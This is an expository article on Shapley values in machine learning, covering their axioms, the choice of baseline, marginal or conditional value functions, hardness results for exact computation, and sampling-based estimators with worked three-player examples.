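# Computing Shapley values: exact algorithms, approximations and the KernelSHAP quadratic program

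## What a Shapley value is and what it is computed for

The Shapley value is a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing the outcome of a joint effort among its participants. Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953 as a measure of what a game is worth to each player. Machine learning researchers later adopted it to divide a model's prediction, a single number, among the model's inputs. It can also divide a model's accuracy among its training examples.

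The rule is easy to state but takes a lot of computation to apply, because its definition uses every subset of the participants, and each extra participant doubles the number of subsets. Much of the work on Shapley values in machine learning therefore concerns how closely the exact answer can be approximated using only some of the subsets.

### Players, coalitions and orderings

The n participants are called players. A coalition is any subset of them, from the empty coalition to the grand coalition, which contains every player. The value function v assigns a number to each coalition, and people often call v itself the game. Computing v for one coalition is one evaluation, and the budget m is the number of evaluations a method may use.

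*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the idea with a company whose profit depends on which employees work that day. An employee's marginal contribution to a coalition is the change in profit when she joins it. She has one marginal contribution for each coalition of colleagues she might join, and these can differ widely.

A player's Shapley value is their expected marginal contribution to the players who come before them in a random order, with all orders equally likely. Shapley (1967) describes it this way in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*. In one of his examples, a landlord owns a cornfield and n − 1 peasants own nothing. A landlord in position k joins k − 1 peasants and adds the whole crop that k − 1 labourers can bring in, so his value is the average of that crop over all n positions. This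 average has only n terms because the peasants are interchangeable. In most games, the worth of every coalition has to be specified separately.

The following game has three players and is small enough to work by hand. Writing v(12) for the value of the coalition of players 1 and 2, let v(none) = 0, v(1) = 6, v(2) = 0, v(3) = 0, v(12) = 12, v(13) = 6, v(23) = 6 and v(123) = 18. Three players can arrive in six orders, with these marginal contributions:

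| Order of arrival | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 12 | 0 | 6 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 12 | 0 | 6 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Sum | 54 | 36 | 18 |
| Average | 9 | 6 | 3 |

The Shapley values are φ = (9, 6, 3). Player 2 is worth nothing alone but still receives 6, because both other players produce more with it.

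The table contains repetitions. Player 1 adds 12 to the coalition of 2 and 3 whichever of those two came first, so the last column of reasoning for that coalition need appear only once, with a larger weight. Collecting the repetitions gives the second form of the definition, a weighted sum over coalitions:

φᵢ = Σ ( s! (n − s − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(S with i) − v(S) )

Here the sum runs over every coalition S that lacks player i, and s is the number of players in S. The weight is a count of orderings: the s players in S can arrive in s! ways before i, the remaining n − s − 1 in (n − s − 1)! ways after, and there are n! orders in all. With three players the weight is 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each single player and 1/3 for a pair. For player 1 this gives 6/3 + 12/6 + 6/6 + 12/3 = 9, as before. Each coalition size has the same total weight, 1/n, so a single coalition counts for most when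 it is very small or very large, where few others share its size. (There is a third form, as the solution of a constrained quadratic program, which dates from 1988.)

### Why this average and no other

One could divide 18 among three players in any number of ways. The usual argument for Shapley's way is a set of four axioms:

- Efficiency: the values of all players sum to v of the grand coalition minus v of the empty one.
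- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them receive the same value.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any coalition receives zero.
- Additivity: if one adds two games together, coalition by coalition, each player's value in the new game is the sum of its values in the old ones.

*The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) restates the theorem that a rule satisfies all four axioms if and only if it is the Shapley value. Game theorists normally set v(none) to zero, but a model's output with no features known is usually not zero, so the first axiom subtracts it. Every row of the table above sums to 18, as efficiency requires.

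The Shapley value can be characterised without additivity, the axiom a sceptic would probably question first, since it is not obvious why fairness in one game should have anything to do with another. *Advances in Value Theory* (Hart, 1990) describes a 1985 result by H. Peyton Young, who kept efficiency and symmetry but replaced the other two axioms with the requirement that a player's value depend only on that player's own marginal contributions. He showed that the Shapley value is still the only rule that qualifies. *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) shows that the standard axioms determine the value of a given game even if they are required to hold only for its subgames and the sums and differences built from those, rather than for all games.

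### Turning a prediction into a game

All of this requires a value function, which a machine-learning model does not provide. The model needs a value for every feature, so it cannot be evaluated with one absent. To explain the prediction for a particular input, the analyst treats each feature as a player, keeps the present features at their values in that input, and must choose what to substitute for the absent ones.

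The simplest choice is a fixed baseline, a second input whose values replace those of the absent features. Take the model f(x) = 6x₁ + 6x₁x₂ + 6x₂x₃, the input (1, 1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0, 0). With features 1 and 2 present, v(12) = f(1, 1, 0) = 12, and computing the other seven coalitions the same way reproduces the game in the table. The Shapley value assigns the first term to feature 1 and splits each of the two products, which are interactions, equally between its features. Feature 1 therefore gets 6 + 3 = 9, feature 2 gets 3 + 3 = 6, and feature 3 gets 3.

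Each evaluation of v in a baseline game takes one run of the model and is exact, but the resulting credits depend on the baseline. Chen and colleagues compare two equivalent linear models, one that codes male as 0 and one that codes it as 1, and explain the same man's prediction with an all-zeros baseline. Gender receives a credit of 0 in the first case and −10 in the second, because zero means male only in the first model.

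A marginal value function averages over many baselines instead of relying on one. It fills in the absent features from each row of a background data set in turn, runs the model on each resulting input, and averages the outputs. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that marginal Shapley values are the average of the baseline Shapley values for the separate rows. Suppose the background data consist of two rows, (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1). The first row gives baseline Shapley values of (9, 6, 3). The second row is identical to the input, so replacing features changes nothing and its Shapley values are all zero. The marginal Shapley values are therefore (4.5, 3, 1.5). They sum to 9, which is the prediction of 18 minus the average prediction of 9 over the background rows.

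The third option, the conditional value function, averages only over cases that match the values of the present features. This gives a different result on the same two rows. Once any one feature is known to be 1, only the row (1, 1, 1) remains, so v is 18 for every coalition except the empty one, where it is 9. In every ordering, the first feature added contributes 9 and the others contribute 0, so the Shapley values are (3, 3, 3).

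So one model, one input and one data set yield two sets of Shapley values, each of which satisfies all four axioms. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) argue that this undermines the uniqueness theorem, because the axioms constrain φ relative to v, while users want guarantees relative to the model. In one of their examples, the function is f = y² and a second feature, x, varies with y in the data. For an unusual input with x = y = 5, the conditional version gives x half of the credit, about 11 points, although x does not occur in the function. They also trained a linear model on records of 442 diabetes patients. The model did not use seven of the ten features, but the conditional values still gave those features credit, while the baseline values gave them zero.

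Whether that is a defect depends on the question. The conditional version would mislead an auditor who wants to know whether a lender's model uses a protected characteristic directly. But it may be what an auditor wants if they suspect that the model reaches the characteristic through correlated features, as Chen and colleagues note. The marginal version has its own drawback, since it runs the model on combinations of values that may never occur together. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, observe that the two versions agree only when the features are independent, and say that the value function is often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based attribution. Which version to use is still disputed. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, works on the conditional version but declines to call it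 the only defensible one, because the two measure different things and recent releases of widely used software default to the marginal one. That seems right, since the theorem picks out one φ for each v but does not determine which v to use.

The players can also be training examples, as in data valuation, where v(S) is the performance, on a separate test set, of a model trained only on the examples in S. Rozemberczki and colleagues define this game alongside others in which the players are whole data sets with different owners, or the members of an ensemble of models. The formula for φ stays the same, but the games differ in how much computation it takes to evaluate v(S) and in the number of players, which may reach many thousands. With training examples, each evaluation requires training a model from scratch.

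### Two separate errors

A reported Shapley value can be wrong because the value function v is wrong or because φ is wrong for that v. Chen and colleagues organise their survey of 24 algorithms around this distinction, which matters because reducing one error does not reduce the other.

Because the Shapley value is additive, the first kind of error, an inaccurate v, changes φ by the Shapley value of the error in v, treated as a game. Suppose we record v(12) in the running game as 15 instead of 12. An exact calculation then returns (9.5, 6.5, 2). Players 1 and 2 each gain 0.5, and player 3 loses 1. The total is still 18, so the efficiency check does not detect the error, and increasing the budget m does not correct it.

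For a baseline game, the first error does not arise once the baseline is fixed. For a marginal game it is mild, because an estimate of v from randomly drawn background rows is right on average, and so is the φ computed from it. Conditional games are much harder to estimate. Chen and colleagues give the example of a person 5.879 feet tall. Hardly anyone in the data will have exactly that height, so there is almost nothing to average over. Accepting heights within 0.025 feet, assuming that the features follow a Gaussian distribution, or training a second model to predict the conditional average generally leaves some systematic error, and none of the nine conditional methods in their catalogue is free of it.

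Gnasso documents a subtler case, in which the value function is the squared gap between the conditional average and the model's actual prediction. Estimating the conditional average from B random draws adds noise, which is also squared and so cannot cancel. This makes the result too large, on average, by the variance of the model's output divided by B. Coalitions with fewer known features tend to have more of that variance, so the excess does not cancel in the marginal contributions, and sampling more orderings does not remove it. With the usual 20 draws, this bias was the only cause he observed of confidence intervals missing the true value too often. His remedy is to split the draws into two independent halves, compute the gap from each, and multiply the two gaps instead of squaring one, which gives the correct value on average.

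The algorithms for computing Shapley values address the second error. They take v as given and aim to recover its φ as accurately as possible with m evaluations. Most of them choose orderings or coalitions at random, so their estimates vary from run to run, and the standard terms for judging them come from statistics.

Bias is the difference between an estimator's average estimate, over many repeated runs, and the true φ. An estimator is unbiased if this difference is zero. Variance is the average squared distance of single estimates from their average. The mean squared error is the average squared distance of the estimates from the true φ, and it equals the square of the bias plus the variance. An estimator is consistent if its estimate converges to the true φ as the sample grows.

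Player 1 in the running game, whose true value is 9, illustrates all four. One estimator draws a single ordering at random and reports player 1's marginal contribution, which is 6 or 12 with equal probability. The average is 9, so the estimator is unbiased. Every estimate misses by 3, so the variance and the mean squared error are both 9. Averaging over k independent orderings reduces both to 9/k, which makes the method consistent. An estimator that always uses the order 1, 2, 3 returns 6 every time. Its variance is zero and its bias is −3, so its mean squared error is also 9, but repetition does not reduce it.

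An estimator can also be both biased and consistent, and its bias can make it more accurate. One such estimator takes k random orderings as before, adds one invented observation of 6 (the equal share of 18 among three players), and divides the total by k + 1. The invented observation lowers the estimate by 3/(k + 1) on average but also reduces its variance, giving a mean squared error of 9/(k + 1). With four orderings that is 1.8, compared with 2.25 for the unbiased average. The gain depends on a decent guess, since an invented observation of 0 would give a larger mean squared error than the unbiased average for every k.

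## Why exact computation is expensive

### Counting the evaluations

Each player is either in a coalition or out of it, so n players form 2ⁿ coalitions, and the formula for φᵢ uses the value of every one of them. A single set of 2ⁿ evaluations serves all n players, because each player's formula uses the same numbers with different weights. That is a large saving over working through the orderings. Twenty players have about a million coalitions but 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings. Even so, at one millisecond per evaluation the count soon becomes unmanageable:

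| Players | Evaluations | Time at 1 ms each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 second |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 17 minutes |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 12 days |
| 50 | 1.13 × 10¹⁵ | 36,000 years |

More computing power helps very little, because each additional player doubles the work. A thousand machines working in parallel can handle about ten more players than one machine in the same time. The limit comes sooner in data valuation, where each subset of the data requires training a model. If training takes one minute, exact values for 20 training examples take about two years.

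### Why a black-box method cannot skip a coalition

A black-box method learns about v only by evaluating it, and a short argument shows that no such method can get the exact φ from fewer than 2ⁿ evaluations.

Each v(S) appears exactly once in φᵢ, always with a nonzero coefficient. The coefficient is (s − 1)!(n − s)!/n! if i belongs to S and −s!(n − s − 1)!/n! if it does not. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) gives an equivalent expression.

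Suppose a method returns an answer without evaluating some coalition T. Take a second game that is identical except that v(T) is larger by c. Every evaluation the method made gives the same number in both games, so it returns the same answer for both. This holds even if the method chooses each coalition based on earlier results, because those results are the same too. But the true φᵢ of the two games differ by c times the coefficient of v(T). In the running game, for example, recording v(12) as 15 instead of 12 shifted the Shapley values by 3 × (1/6, 1/6, −1/3). The method's answer is therefore wrong for at least one of the two games.

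The argument holds only if both games are possible. If we know in advance that v is a sum of separate contributions from single players, then changing v(T) alone would give a game that no longer has this form, and n + 1 evaluations are enough. So any method that is both exact and fast must use some information about v besides its values.

### Knowing the formula does not always help

Deng and Papadimitriou (1994), in *On the Complexity of Cooperative Solution Concepts*, point out that whether computing Shapley values is tractable depends on how the game is described. A problem is tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the input. If the input is a table of all 2ⁿ coalition values, even the full sum over coalitions counts as tractable, because the length of the input is already exponential in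 the number of players n. The question is therefore only interesting for games with a short description.

Shapley values are easy to compute exactly for some games. In one, the players are cities, certain pairs of cities share a highway with a known income, and a coalition earns the income of every highway between its members. Each city's Shapley value is half the total income of the highways that touch it. If groups of k players earn the income instead of pairs, each player gets 1/k of what each of its groups earns. The same rule split each product in the running game equally between its two features.

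Shapley values are hard to compute for some other games with equally short descriptions. In a weighted majority game, each player has a number of votes, and v(S) is 1 if S holds more than half of all votes and 0 otherwise. Deng and Papadimitriou proved that computing Shapley values for these games is #P-complete.

The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") consists of counting problems. The class NP contains yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers are easy to check, such as whether some subset of a list of integers adds up to exactly half the total. The corresponding #P problem is to count those subsets. A problem is #P-hard if a fast (polynomial-time) algorithm for it would give one for every problem in #P, and #P-complete if it also belongs to #P. Nobody has found such an algorithm for any #P-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

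The proof turns the subset-counting problem into a vote. For example, the integers 1, 2, 3 and 4 become the numbers of votes held by four players, and a fifth player gets one vote. A coalition needs 6 of the 11 votes to win, so the fifth player makes a difference only to a coalition that holds exactly 5. The two such coalitions, {1, 4} and {2, 3}, each have two members and therefore weight 2! 2!/5! = 1/30, so the fifth player's Shapley value is 2/30. Anyone who can compute that value can count the subsets by multiplying it by 30. The general proof works the same way, starting from lists in which all the solutions have the same size.

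The difficulty depends on large numbers. When the votes are small integers, dynamic programming can count the subsets quickly.

### Which models are tractable

A trained model also has a known formula. In *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) studied when knowing the formula is enough to compute SHAP scores efficiently. SHAP scores are what machine learning researchers usually call the Shapley values of a single prediction. The paper uses the conditional value function and starts with independent features, for which the conditional and marginal versions agree. In this setting, its main theorem is that computing the SHAP scores of any model is as hard as computing the model's average output, up to polynomial extra work.

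Half of this follows from efficiency, the property that the scores sum to the prediction minus the average output. Anyone who has the scores can therefore find the average by subtracting their sum from the prediction.

The other half recovers a sum over 2ⁿ coalitions from n + 1 averages. The weights in φᵢ depend only on coalition size, so we only need the total of v over all coalitions of each size. To find these totals, we choose a number z and fix each feature independently at its value in the input with probability z/(1 + z), and otherwise draw it from its usual distribution. The fixed features form a random coalition. The model's average output under this scheme, multiplied by (1 + z)ⁿ, is a polynomial in z whose coefficient on zᵏ is the total of v over coalitions of size k. Because the features are independent, the scheme only changes each feature's probabilities, so any routine that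 can compute the model's average output can also compute this one. Using n + 1 different values of z gives n + 1 linear equations, which determine the totals.

Player 1 in the running game shows how the totals lead to φ. The model is 6x₁ + 6x₁x₂ + 6x₂x₃, and absent features are set to 0. With q = z/(1 + z), the average output is 6 + 6q + 6q² when feature 1 is present and 6q² when it is absent. Multiplying the difference by (1 + z)², with one factor of 1 + z for each of the two remaining features, gives 6 + 18z + 12z². The coefficients are player 1's total marginal contributions to coalitions of size 0, 1 and 2. Weighting them by 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3 gives φ₁ = 2 + 3 + 4 = 9.

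The theorem reduces a question about Shapley values to an easier one about averages. For a decision tree, the average is the sum over leaves of each leaf's value times the probability of reaching it, so SHAP scores are tractable. They are also tractable for linear regression and for ensembles that add up the outputs of many trees. (Practical algorithms for these models are a separate matter, since polynomial time can still be slow.)

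Logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum of the features through an S-shaped curve to produce a probability, is not on the list. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that computing its average output is #P-hard, even when the inputs are uniformly distributed, by reduction from counting the ways to split a list of integers into two groups with equal sums. The weighted majority game contains much the same problem, because with large enough weights the S-curve is close to a step and the model acts as a weighted vote. Neural networks with sigmoid activations include logistic regression as a special case, so they are #P-hard too. The result for logistic regression applies to the predicted probability. The log-odds are a linear function of the features, so explaining them instead avoids the difficulty.

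In *The Tractability of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations over Deterministic and Decomposable Boolean Circuits*, Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2020) showed that SHAP scores can be computed in polynomial time for yes-or-no classifiers built from logic gates if the circuit is both decomposable and deterministic. A circuit is decomposable if the inputs to each AND gate depend on different features, and deterministic if no two inputs to an OR gate can be true together. With both properties, an algorithm can multiply probabilities at the AND gates and add them at the OR gates. The problem is #P-hard if the circuit has only one of the two properties.

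### Dependent features and other value functions

Real features are rarely independent, and without independence the conditional version becomes hard to compute even for simple models and distributions. Van den Broeck and colleagues showed that, for a model that outputs one of its features, even deciding whether a SHAP score exceeds a given threshold is NP-hard if the features follow a naive Bayes distribution. In such a distribution, the features are independent once the value of one particular variable is known.

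Computing conditional scores remains #P-hard when the data set itself is used as the distribution, even though one pass over the rows gives the average output of any model. Therefore, unless #P-hard problems can be solved in polynomial time, the tree algorithm published by Lundberg and colleagues in 2020 cannot be repaired to compute conditional scores exactly and still run in polynomial time.

This work left open whether the same is true of the baseline and marginal value functions. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) showed in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* that it often is not. For linear regression, decision trees and tree ensembles that add up their outputs, baseline and marginal Shapley values take polynomial time even when the features come from a hidden Markov model, a family of distributions that includes independent features and any finite data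 set. For the same models, conditional values are NP-hard to compute on a data set. The choice of value function therefore also affects how hard the scores are to compute. This probably helps explain why software so often defaults to the marginal version, though it is not an argument for that version.

For other models, even the baseline version is hard. Marzouk and colleagues proved this for sigmoid networks by building networks that imitate weighted majority games. They also proved it for tree ensembles that decide by majority vote, starting from a logical formula with m clauses, all of which must hold. They build one tree per clause, which votes 1 if the clause holds and an extra feature is present. They then add m − 1 trees that always vote 0, so the ensemble outputs 1 only if all m clause trees vote 1. The input is all ones and the baseline is all zeros, so each coalition of the original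 features is one assignment of true and false to the variables. The extra feature then has a positive Shapley value exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula, and deciding whether one does is an NP-complete problem.

Computing Shapley values is therefore tractable for an ensemble that averages its trees' outputs, but not for one that takes a majority vote. "Random forest" can mean either, so the claim that Shapley values are easy to compute for random forests holds only for those that average.

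### Exact, multiplicative and additive error

Most users do not need the exact value of φ and can use an approximation. Whether an approximation is easier to compute depends on how one measures the error.

A multiplicative approximation must be within a constant factor of the true value, for example between half and twice φᵢ. The estimate must therefore be exactly zero whenever φᵢ is zero, and Musco and Witter show that this makes the problem hard. Consider one game in which v is 0 for every coalition and another in which v is positive for a single unknown coalition and 0 for the rest. Every Shapley value is 0 in the first game, while the members of the unknown coalition have positive values in the second. A multiplicative approximation must tell the two games apart, and a black-box method may have to try all 2ⁿ coalitions to do so. If v is given as a logic circuit instead, telling them apart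 means deciding whether any input makes the circuit output 1, which is NP-complete.

Multiplicative approximation remains hard in general even when algorithms can use randomness. *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (2021), the extended version of the work on Boolean circuits, shows this for formulas in disjunctive normal form, which are lists of alternatives joined by OR. Under standard assumptions, no efficient randomised algorithm can approximate the SHAP scores of these formulas to within an arbitrarily chosen percentage, or reliably decide which of two features has the higher score.

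An additive approximation has to be within a fixed distance ε of φᵢ, and the same pair of games is easy to approximate by this measure. If there are 50 players, and the special coalition has 25 members and a value of 1, each member's Shapley value is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶, so a method that always returns zero is accurate enough for any practical purpose.

Random sampling achieves additive accuracy whenever the marginal contributions are bounded. If they all lie between a and b, the average of k independent random draws has a variance of at most (b − a)²/(4k), regardless of the number of players. For player 1 in the running game, this bound equals the actual variance, 9/k. Without bounds on the contributions, the guarantee fails because a single unsampled coalition could have a value large enough to shift φ by any amount.

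A guarantee of additive accuracy may be too weak when the Shapley values are small. An error of 0.005 is negligible for a feature that accounts for a third of a predicted probability. But if an accuracy of 0.9 is divided among 10,000 training examples, the average example is worth 0.00009, and the same error would make their ranking meaningless.

### Hard in the worst case, often easy in practice

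A hardness theorem about a class of models rules out a fast algorithm that is correct for every model in the class, but it doesn't show how many of those models are hard. The proofs use models built to encode a combinatorial problem, with weights chosen so that a few coalitions balance exactly, or with a single coalition that behaves differently from all the others. Training on ordinary data is not especially likely to produce such models.

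Musco and Witter estimated Shapley values on eight common data sets with a budget of 10n evaluations. With their best-performing method, the median squared error was below 1 per cent of the squared length of φ on every data set. For the Adult data, which have 12 features, 120 evaluations out of a possible 4,096 reduced the error to about 0.1 per cent. On the four smallest data sets, they also measured how much of v a sum over single players fails to reproduce. The median ratio of the part it misses to the part it captures ranged from 0.14 to 0.40, so these games were mostly additive, and additive games need few evaluations.

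This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from a favourable case. Measuring an estimator's error requires the exact answer, so Musco and Witter used tree ensembles, for which exact values are tractable. For a neural network with hundreds of features, nobody can compute the true φ for comparison, so trust in the estimate has to rest on sampling theory and on how much the estimate varies between runs.

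## Sampling orderings and coalitions, 1960 onwards

The Shapley value is an average over orderings, so one can estimate it from a random sample of orderings. Irwin Mann and Lloyd Shapley did this for the United States Electoral College in 1960, in RAND's *Values of Large Games, IV*. The Electoral College is a weighted majority game whose players are the states, and it has too many coalitions to evaluate each one.

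In any ordering of the states, exactly one is pivotal, the one whose votes take the running total past half. Its marginal contribution is 1 and every other state's is 0. A state's Shapley value is therefore the probability that it is pivotal in a random ordering. The share of sampled orderings in which it is pivotal is an unbiased estimate of that probability.

In *Values of Large Games, VI*, Mann and Shapley (1962) computed the values of a 51-player version exactly, which is feasible because electoral votes are small integers. Both studies concluded that the system favours the larger states.

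### One ordering at a time

Castro, Gómez and Tejada (2009), in *Polynomial calculation of the Shapley value based on sampling*, gave a version for any game. It is now usually called permutation sampling, and it works as follows:

1. Draw an ordering of the n players at random, with all n! orderings equally likely.
2. Evaluate the empty coalition, then add the players one at a time in that order and evaluate v after each.
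3. Subtract each evaluation from the next to get every player's marginal contribution.
4. Repeat until there are k independent orderings, and average each player's k marginal contributions.

Suppose the first ordering drawn in the running game is 2, 3, 1. The evaluations are 0, 0, 6 and 18, so player 2 contributes 0, player 3 contributes 6 and player 1 contributes 12.

One ordering takes n + 1 evaluations of v and yields a marginal contribution for each of the n players. Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues (2021) point out in *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* that this is about half the evaluations needed to compute the n contributions separately, because consecutive contributions share an evaluation. Storing the results saves further evaluations. The empty and grand coalitions occur in every ordering, and other coalitions recur often enough that *Practical do-Shapley Explanations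 with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) recommends keeping every value of v already computed.

The estimates are unbiased and consistent. They also satisfy efficiency exactly for any number of sampled orderings, because the contributions in each ordering add up to the correct total. A correct total is therefore no evidence that the individual values are accurate.

### From games to predictions

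*An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) used sampling to explain individual predictions. In the form that became standard, the method estimates the credit of feature i by drawing a random ordering of the features and a random row of background data, then building two inputs. Both take the features before i in the ordering from the input being explained and the features after i from the background row. Feature i comes from the explained input in one and from the background row in the other. The difference between the model's two outputs is one sample of i's marginal contribution.

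The average of these differences converges to the marginal Shapley value without computing v exactly for any coalition. Whether this saves work depends on the size of the background data. With the two background rows used earlier, (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1), a single sample for feature 1 is 0 half the time and otherwise 6 or 12 with equal probability. Its mean is the correct 4.5, and its variance is 24.75. Averaging over both rows first doubles the number of model runs but reduces the variance to 2.25, so it is the better choice here. With 1,000 rows, averaging takes 1,000 times as many model runs, and it is worthwhile only if the choice of row accounts for more than 99.9 per cent of the variance.

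In a 2014 follow-up paper, Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied the method to regression models as well as classifiers and gave more of the samples to features whose contributions vary more.

### How many orderings are enough

The standard deviation of an estimate from k random orderings is proportional to 1/√k, so halving the error takes four times as many orderings. In *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation* (2013), Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues used Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to sums of independent bounded quantities, to derive a probabilistic bound on the error.

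Suppose that a player's marginal contributions all lie in an interval of length r. For the sum of k independent contributions, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of a deviation of t or more from the expected sum to 2 exp(−2t²/(kr²)). The estimate is the sum divided by k, so it misses φᵢ by at least ε exactly when the sum deviates by at least kε. Substituting t = kε gives

Pr( |estimate − φᵢ| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2kε²/r²)

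Setting the right-hand side to at most δ, the acceptable probability of failure, and solving for k gives the number of orderings:

k ≥ r² ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For r = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives ln(40)/0.0002, or 18,445 orderings. This number does not depend on the number of players, although each ordering takes longer when there are more players.

Here r is the range of the marginal contributions, which can be wider than the range of v. If v is a classification accuracy between 0 and 1, an additional training example can raise or lower it, so without further information the contributions can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. Then r = 2, and the required number of orderings is 73,778, four times as many as for r = 1.

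This guarantee covers one player. To cover all n at once, each can be allowed a failure probability of δ/n, so that the probabilities add up to at most δ. This replaces ln(2/δ) with ln(2n/δ). For 100 players with r = 1, the number of orderings required rises from 18,445 to 41,471, or about 4.2 million evaluations. Keeping the straight-line distance between the whole vector of estimates and φ below ε is much more demanding. *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (2019) includes an extra factor of n in the number of orderings for that target, because n small errors can add up to a large distance.

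### Maleki's objection to the central limit theorem

Castro, Gómez and Tejada based their confidence intervals on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent draws is approximately normally distributed. Maleki and colleagues objected that the theorem holds only in the limit. With a finite sample, the approximation has an error that nobody can quantify without knowing how the marginal contributions are distributed.

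A player might add 1 in one ordering out of 1,000 and nothing in the others. A sample of 100 orderings then has a 90 per cent chance of recording only contributions of 0. If it does, the estimated variance is also 0, and the nominal 95 per cent confidence interval is the single point 0, which misses the true value of 0.001. An error this small may not matter, but it would if the rare contribution were 1,000, because the true value would then be 1.

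Their alternatives hold for any sample size but require the analyst to know something about the contributions in advance. If the range is known, Hoeffding's inequality applies. If only the variance σ² is known, Chebyshev's inequality gives k ≥ σ²/(δε²). For player 1 in the running game, whose contributions have a range of 6 and a variance of 9, an error below 0.5 with 95 per cent confidence requires:

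| Method | What one must know | Orderings |
|---|---|---|
| Central limit theorem | Variance, usually estimated from the sample | 139 |
| Hoeffding | Range | 266 |
| Chebyshev | Variance | 720 |

Chebyshev's inequality requires more orderings than Hoeffding's here because the variance is as large as the range permits. At this confidence level, it requires fewer when the variance is below about 9 per cent of the squared range, as happens when most contributions are close together and a few are extreme.

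Maleki and colleagues also derived a bound for players whose range of contributions is much larger than their Shapley value. Its error grows with √r instead of r. By their own formula, the Hoeffding error shrinks like 1/√k, the same as the new bound, but they describe it as shrinking like 1/k and present the choice between the bounds as a trade-off. The new bound contains unspecified constants, so it cannot be used to calculate a sample size.

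The objection is correct, but in practice the range is known for some models, such as those that predict a probability, and usually unknown for others, such as those that predict house prices. When the range is unknown, taking r from the largest contribution in the sample would bring back the problem that Maleki and colleagues describe, so an approximate interval is often the only one available.

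### Stratifying by coalition size

Several methods reduce the variance without taking more samples. Stratified sampling divides the marginal contributions into groups, called strata, samples each group separately and combines the group means. Maleki and colleagues group a player's contributions by the size of the coalition the player joins. All n sizes have equal weight in the Shapley value φᵢ, so φᵢ is the unweighted average of the n group means.

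Player 1 in the running game adds 6 to the empty coalition, 12 or 6 to a single player, and 12 to a pair. The group means are 6, 9 and 12, which average 9. One draw from each group gives an estimate with a variance of 1, because only the middle group varies. Three random orderings give a variance of 3, because they may by chance contain too many small coalitions or too many large ones.

Drawing repeatedly from a group that does not vary is wasteful. With ten draws, taking one from each of the two constant groups and eight from the middle one reduces the variance to 0.125, compared with 0.9 for ten random orderings. The analyst usually does not know in advance which groups vary. In *Improving polynomial estimation of the Shapley value by stratified random sampling* (2017), Castro Cantalejo, Gómez González and colleagues allocated the draws according to the variance in each group and reported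 average gains of around 30 per cent.

Maleki and colleagues instead allocated draws by assuming that upper and lower bounds on v(S) grow in proportion to the size of S. The range of contributions to coalitions of size s then grows in proportion to s + 1, and their error bound is smallest when the number of draws for each size is proportional to (s + 1)^(2/3). With 100 players, the largest size therefore gets about 22 times as many draws as the smallest.

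With stratification, each of the n players has n strata, and each stratum needs at least one marginal contribution, so the minimum is about 2n² evaluations if none are shared. Because this minimum is high, Mitchell and colleagues left the method out of their tests on data sets with 90 and 107 features.

In 1972, Guillermo Owen devised a related method that replaces the coalition size with a probability q. Each of the other players joins the coalition independently with probability q, and φᵢ is the average of i's expected marginal contribution as q runs from 0 to 1. For player 1 in the running game, the expected contribution is 6 + 6q, which again averages 9. Software estimates this average by sampling coalitions at a grid of q values.

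### Pairing an ordering with its reverse

For the same number of orderings, drawing them in pairs gives a more accurate estimate than drawing them independently if a player's contributions within each pair are negatively correlated. If that correlation is ρ and a single contribution has variance σ², the average over k orderings has variance σ²(1 + ρ)/k. Statisticians call this antithetic sampling, and the simplest version pairs each random ordering with its reverse.

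In the running game, the players' marginal contributions are 6, 6 and 6 in the ordering 1, 2, 3, and 12, 6 and 0 in its reverse. Their averages are (9, 6, 3), the exact Shapley values. The other two pairs of opposite orderings in the table also average to (9, 6, 3), so for every player whose contributions vary, the correlation between the contributions in an ordering and in its reverse is −1.

This works because the game contains no interaction of more than two players. In any ordering, the later of two interacting players receives the whole value of their interaction. Reversing the ordering gives that value to the other player, so averaging the two orderings produces the equal split that the Shapley value requires. The method fails for an interaction among three players. If v were 6 for the grand coalition and 0 for every other coalition, the same pair of orderings would give (3, 0, 3) instead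 of the Shapley values (2, 2, 2), because the middle player never arrives last.

The pair of orderings 1, 2, 3 and 3, 2, 1 never evaluates v(2) or v(13). As with any method that skips a coalition, no one can be sure the answer is exact without already knowing the form of the game.

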